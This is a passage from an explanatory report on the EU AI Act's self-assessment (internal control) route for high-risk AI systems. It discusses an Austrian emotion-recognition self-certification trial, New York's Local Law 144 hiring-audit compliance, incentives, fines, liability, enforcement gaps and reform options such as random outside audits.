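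PIP's fraud would probably have deceived any assessor, inside or outside the firm, who relied on the company's own documents. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The AI Act goes further than the old device rules in one respect, by requiring a notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests to carry out adequate tests itself.

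### A trial with emotion recognition

The closest thing to a worked example for AI comes from Austria. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald describe how they assessed and improved their own facial emotion recognition system. The system is a rebuilt version of software from an interactive art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's expression and a film changes in response. It classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

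The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions of trustworthiness, and the researchers applied two of them, reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried medium risk for this use, but they were left out for lack of time.

The first version of the system was right about 54% of the time. Its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% that an even split between four categories would give. The researchers had missed this second problem in an earlier assessment based mainly on documents, and found it only when they tested the model. They also had no demographic labels for the training images, so they could not compare the model's accuracy across groups. After generating labels with other software, they found that the images were heavily skewed towards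 white faces.

They then enlarged the model, added a third image collection and changed the training method. Accuracy rose to 68%, above their minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. Part of the gain may come from the change of data, because the two versions used different collections of images. If the 79% is an average over all test images, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

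On fairness, the model was right for 70% of female faces and 66% of male ones. Accuracy was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American. The researchers called this gap of almost eight points acceptable but did not state a limit. Accuracy was 46% for people over 70. The researchers could not find more training images of older people and noted that this group was not the installation's main audience. They concluded that the system met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions, but acknowledged that the problem with older faces would have to be fixed before another kind of deployment.

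Autischer and colleagues state that this was not a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it does not replace the legal procedure that leads to an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Until harmonised standards or common specifications exist, a provider of an emotion recognition system will also need a notified body.

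The trial covered only one small system, but it shows that self-assessment can uncover real faults and lead a team to fix them. The assessment relied heavily on testing, and Annex VI requires no new tests. The researchers had no product to sell and published their weak results. A company with a launch date might have set a different threshold for acceptable accuracy, and outsiders might not have seen the figures for older faces.

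### When employers decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor compare the software's results by sex and race each year. The employer must also publish the audit and notify applicants. But the employer decides whether the law applies, which it does only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions. Two employers can use the same software and reach different answers, because one gives the score more weight than any other factor and the other says it doesn't.

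*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). These numbers are surprisingly low, given surveys suggesting that hiring software is widespread, but they don't measure lawbreaking. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have concluded that the law didn't cover it, might be ignoring the law, or might have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell how many employers are breaking the law.

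The published audits are probably also skewed toward good results. Nearly all reported that the less-selected groups passed at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. Employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private, since publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination. The law's own fines, by contrast, were $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city when they published.

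The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city's enforcement agency had found one. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144* says instead that the agency had identified no violations, and adds that it relied on complaints. Applicants who don't know that software screened them have little reason to complain. A summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

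The AI Act closes part of this gap by requiring companies to register exempted systems, which gives authorities a list of claims to check. The list will not cover companies that decide their software falls outside Annex III altogether, or that never consider the question.

### Annex VI is still untested

No study yet shows how well providers carry out Annex VI assessments, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Nobody knows how often an independent retest would confirm a provider's declaration, or how often providers will wrongly claim the exemption. No one has compared AI systems assessed by notified bodies with those assessed by their providers. Even after 2027 that comparison will be difficult, because most systems that go to a notified body will be biometric and most of the others will not.

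Most providers of Annex III systems must enter them in the EU database, so researchers will be able to draw a random sample of declared systems, whereas the inspectors who bought lamps picked ones that already looked suspicious. Researchers will still need access to a system to test it, and only the authorities can demand the technical file.

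## Arguments for and against self-assessment of high-risk AI

Critics and defenders of self-assessment have no record of Annex VI assessments to draw on, so they argue from incentives, the wording of the requirements and experience with other products. Much of the criticism dates from 2021, when the Commission published its draft, and lawmakers have since addressed some of it.

### Why lawmakers chose internal control

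The official reason for self-assessment, given in Recital 125 of the AI Act, is that certifiers are experienced in product safety, while stand-alone AI systems pose different kinds of risk. Lawmakers therefore limited third-party assessment of these systems to biometrics, at least initially. The Commission had reasoned similarly in 2021. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) reports the Commission's argument that the AI sector was changing quickly, that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that providers were best placed to intervene early in a system's development.

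Self-assessment makes early intervention easier because an internal team can question the training data while its colleagues are still choosing it. An outside auditor usually sees a finished system and a set of documents. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira et al., 2024) considers internal audits insufficient but grants that developers have the fullest access to their own systems. It adds that internal audits put the burden of preventing harm on the companies that profit.

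Third-party assessment would also add cost and delay. A small company would have to pay a notified body and wait its turn, and might have to do so again after each substantial modification. Events since 2021 support the concern about delay. Notified bodies are behind schedule even though biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need one. The queue would be far longer if every credit-scoring and CV-screening system needed one too.

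However, the argument that certifiers lack experience with AI could justify self-assessment indefinitely. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) notes that notified bodies also explain rules to companies, pass on know-how and report problems to regulators and standard-setters. If hardly any AI systems need a notified body, few certifiers will gain experience with AI. The Commission must consider their capacity before it uses Article 43(6) to extend third-party assessment, so in 2030 it could give the same reason for keeping self-assessment.

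The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, drew the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) argues that third parties should generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on the market, because nobody yet fully understands the risks. (The opinion's summary uses the stronger word "always".) The two bodies acknowledged that EU data protection law does not require third-party assessment, even for high-risk processing of personal data.

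### The provider profits from a favourable finding

A provider that assesses its own system has an incentive to pass it, because it can then start selling the system and avoid the delay and expense of failing. Mökander and colleagues warn that internal audits carry a greater risk of collusion between the auditor and the audited. Hartmann and colleagues describe a subtler problem that doesn't require anyone to lie. Researchers have proposed so many measures of fairness that a company trying enough of them on enough subgroups can probably find one that makes its system look fair. Urging developers to act ethically seems to do little about this. In one experiment that Hartmann and colleagues cite, telling developers to follow a code of ethics made no noticeable difference to their decisions.

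Defenders reply that a false declaration exposes the provider to fines and liability. How well fines deter depends on the chance of getting caught. The CV-screening company with a turnover of €6 million faces a maximum fine of €180,000. Suppose correcting a bias in its system would cost €50,000. If the company cared only about money and expected the maximum fine, it would correct the bias only if it put the chance of detection above 28%. At a 5% chance, the expected fine is €9,000. Real deterrence is stronger, because this calculation leaves out lost customers, a possible ban on sales and the many managers who would fix the problem anyway. But an authority may well impose less than the maximum fine.

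Lawmakers also weakened this deterrent after 2021. The draft allowed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of turnover for breaching the data-quality requirements, and up to €10 million or 2% for giving authorities misleading information. The final law halved these percentages to 3% and 1%.

Liability to injured people will increase the pressure on some providers. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A claimant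 could therefore use such a breach against a provider that wrongly declared its system compliant.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of private data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not grounds for a claim by themselves. The directive is therefore a real sanction for the maker of an AI system that controls a water supply, but almost none for the maker of a CV-screening system. A rejected applicant would have to rely on other law, such as national anti-discrimination rules. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

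Critics who oppose self-assessment because of the provider's incentives should also consider who chooses and pays an outside assessor. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that the provider normally chooses its notified body. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on financial auditing which found that auditors tend to favour the clients who pay them. They also cite Wirecard, a German payments company whose auditors examined it several times without exposing its fraud, which investigative journalists eventually uncovered. A notified body's conflict of interest is probably milder than the provider's, because the body has other clients and could lose its official designation.

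### The requirements call for value judgements

An engineer can measure whether a kettle leaks more current than the standard allows, but judging whether a hiring system has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, or leaves an acceptable risk to fundamental rights, depends partly on how much error and unfairness people should have to tolerate. Mökander and colleagues argue that an audit needs a realistic benchmark and that the draft Act often lacked one. For example, it required training data to be "free of errors", which no large dataset is. Lawmakers changed the rule to require this only "to the best extent possible". Providers can meet the new rule, but inspectors will find it harder to show that a provider has broken it.

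Fairness is even harder to assess because reasonable definitions of it conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A system that shortlists 80% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, selects 40 men and 24 women. Qualified men and women have the same chance of selection, but women overall are selected at 60% of the men's rate, below the 80% rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. More testing will not settle which comparison matters, and without a standard, Annex VI leaves that decision to the company that sells the system.

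A common defence of self-assessment is that harmonised standards can specify the measure and the limit, so that a provider and an inspector would check the same number. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that this leaves those choices to CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with no experience of fundamental rights, where they expect "the real rule-making" to happen. They also doubt that the EU can lawfully do this. Consumer groups rarely have the money or expertise to take part in writing standards, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the result. The Commission keeps some control over standards and could write common specifications instead, though in 2021 it had given no sign of wanting to.

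Hartmann and colleagues add that a fixed target encourages companies to game it. If a standard required a pass-rate ratio of at least 80%, companies would tune their systems to reach 80% and might neglect other kinds of unfairness. This is a reason to revise standards often and test for more than they require, but a weak reason to do without them, because a company with no standard can choose a target it already meets.

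Vague requirements are a better reason to clarify the rules than to require outside assessors, who would have to interpret the same words and might well disagree with one another.

Providers also have to judge which procedure applies to them. Mökander and colleagues found the 2021 draft circular because they read it as allowing internal control only for systems that already complied, even though the assessment was supposed to establish compliance. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the same draft as making the procedure depend on the area of use and on whether standards existed, which is roughly how the law in force works. A milder version of the problem remains for biometric systems, whose providers judge for themselves whether they have applied the standards in full. If they wrongly conclude that they have, no notified body will assess the system. The exemption in Article 6(3), which was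 not in the draft, calls for a similar judgement from providers in every Annex III area.

### Nobody may notice a wrong declaration

In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius raised enforcement as a significant concern about the draft. The Commission had estimated in its impact assessment that enforcing the whole Act would take between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff at member-state level. They called this estimate "dangerously optimistic" and noted that the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of employees. The draft also gave people affected by AI no right to complain. The EDPB and EDPS called the absence of affected people from the text a "blind spot" and asked lawmakers to add rights and remedies.

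Lawmakers did add some protections for people affected by AI systems. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can now complain to a market surveillance authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, employers will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. In New York, applicants often did not know that software had screened them. Applicants significantly affected by such a decision in the EU can also ask for an explanation of the system's role. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Together with registration and the authorities' access to documents, these rules address much of the 2021 criticism.

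Job applicants scored by AI software won't know whether it is biased. A woman who receives a low score can't see that other women with similar CVs did too, and any explanation she gets will cover only her case. The provider may not know either, since the employers hold most of the results. It must report an incident only once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and Mökander and colleagues observe that this is seldom possible for indirect harms. A complaint under the AI Act gives the authority information but does not oblige it to decide the complainant's case. Under data protection law, by contrast, people can take an authority to court if it fails to deal with their complaint.

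In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers relying on the Article 6(3) exemption should no longer have to register their systems. Parliament and the Council refused, the law firm Cooley reports, and the 2026 amendments kept the duty in a simpler form. But the amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. They instead require the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers will be able to adapt the plan to their own organisation, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

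Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers, journalists and civil society groups should do some of the checking, because they have often found problems that companies and officials missed. In the *Gender Shades* study, two researchers tested commercial face-analysis software through the ordinary customer interface and found that it worked worst for darker-skinned women. Several companies then improved their products. The US government's regular tests of face recognition software had not measured differences between demographic groups.

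However, the method requires access, and a CV-screening system sold only to employers has no public interface. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms. The AI Act has no equivalent for high-risk systems. Hartmann and colleagues want lawmakers to add one that also covers journalists and campaign groups, whom the Digital Services Act may leave out.

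### Some harm comes before any correction

Taking a dangerous lamp off the market keeps the unsold lamps from hurting anyone, but withdrawing an AI system does nothing for the people it has already misjudged. Hartmann and colleagues cite a system in Rotterdam that was biased against immigrants and frequently marked them as likely welfare fraudsters. Correcting such a system later does not undo the months a family spent under investigation. The EDPB and EDPS described the effect of remote biometric identification on people's expectation of anonymity in public as irreversible, although they wanted a general ban on its use in public spaces.

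If the arguments about incentives and vague requirements are sound, the prospect of irreversible harm strengthens them, because it makes any assessor's mistakes more serious. It is not an independent reason to prefer an outside assessor, since the AI Act already requires an assessment, in most cases by the provider, before a high-risk system goes on the market.

This reply does not apply to a large group of systems: those on the market before December 2027, which may never need an assessment if their design stays the same. The EDPB and EDPS objected to this exemption in 2021 and wanted existing systems to comply after a transitional period. Lawmakers kept it, except for systems intended for public authorities.

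Some harm also depends on how a customer uses the system, which no assessor can fully predict before sale. The AI Act therefore requires some users to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights themselves. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys a CV-screening system is exempt.

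### Designs between self-assessment and certification

The least expensive reform would be to require a separate internal reviewer. ISO/IEC 17050 already recommends that the reviewer and the signatory be different people, and the AI Act could go further by requiring a reviewer who did not build or test the system. This would catch honest mistakes, such as a planned test that nobody ran. It would do little about the company's financial interest in passing the assessment, because the reviewer would still work for the company. A company with forty employees might also struggle to find a competent reviewer who had not worked on the system.

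Publishing more of the self-assessment would help outsiders. Most declarations for Annex III systems will be in the EU database, but they contain no evidence. The instructions for use, which are public for most of these systems, must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, but the test reports remain in the confidential technical file. Mökander and colleagues suggest publishing the assessment process as well, including the trade-offs the provider made. A rejected applicant's lawyer could then see which definition of fairness the company had used and which groups it had left out. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, and some would write less candid files if they knew the public would read them. Publishing a standard set of test results while keeping the files confidential might avoid most of these problems.

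Random outside audits are the most promising of these designs, mainly because they could show how often declarations are wrong. Mökander and colleagues propose occasional independent audits of providers' quality management systems. If authorities drew AI systems at random from the database and had them retested, they could estimate the error rate. If auditors retested 100 systems and found 20 wrong declarations, the true rate would probably lie between about 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to show whether self-assessment has a serious problem. Random audits would do less to deter wrong declarations, since a 5% chance of an audit is a small threat to a company that faces a modest fine. The Digital Services Act is much stricter with the largest platforms, which must undergo an independent audit every year and may not keep the same auditor for more than ten years in a row.

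The Commission could also require third-party assessment for selected uses under Article 43(6), without asking Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The best candidates are probably systems that help decide on asylum, policing and public benefits, because the people affected cannot go to a competitor and a wrong decision can be very hard to undo. A public body could do the assessment instead of a private company chosen by the provider. The European Union has made the Commission responsible for assessing, before sale, systems that the AI Office supervises and that need third-party assessment.

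According to Cooley, industry and member states raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation, and lawmakers recently responded by extending deadlines and reducing paperwork. They did not change the rule on internal control for the seven non-biometric areas. Before changing that rule under Article 43(6), the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked, but the Act does not require the random audits that would provide reliable evidence of this.
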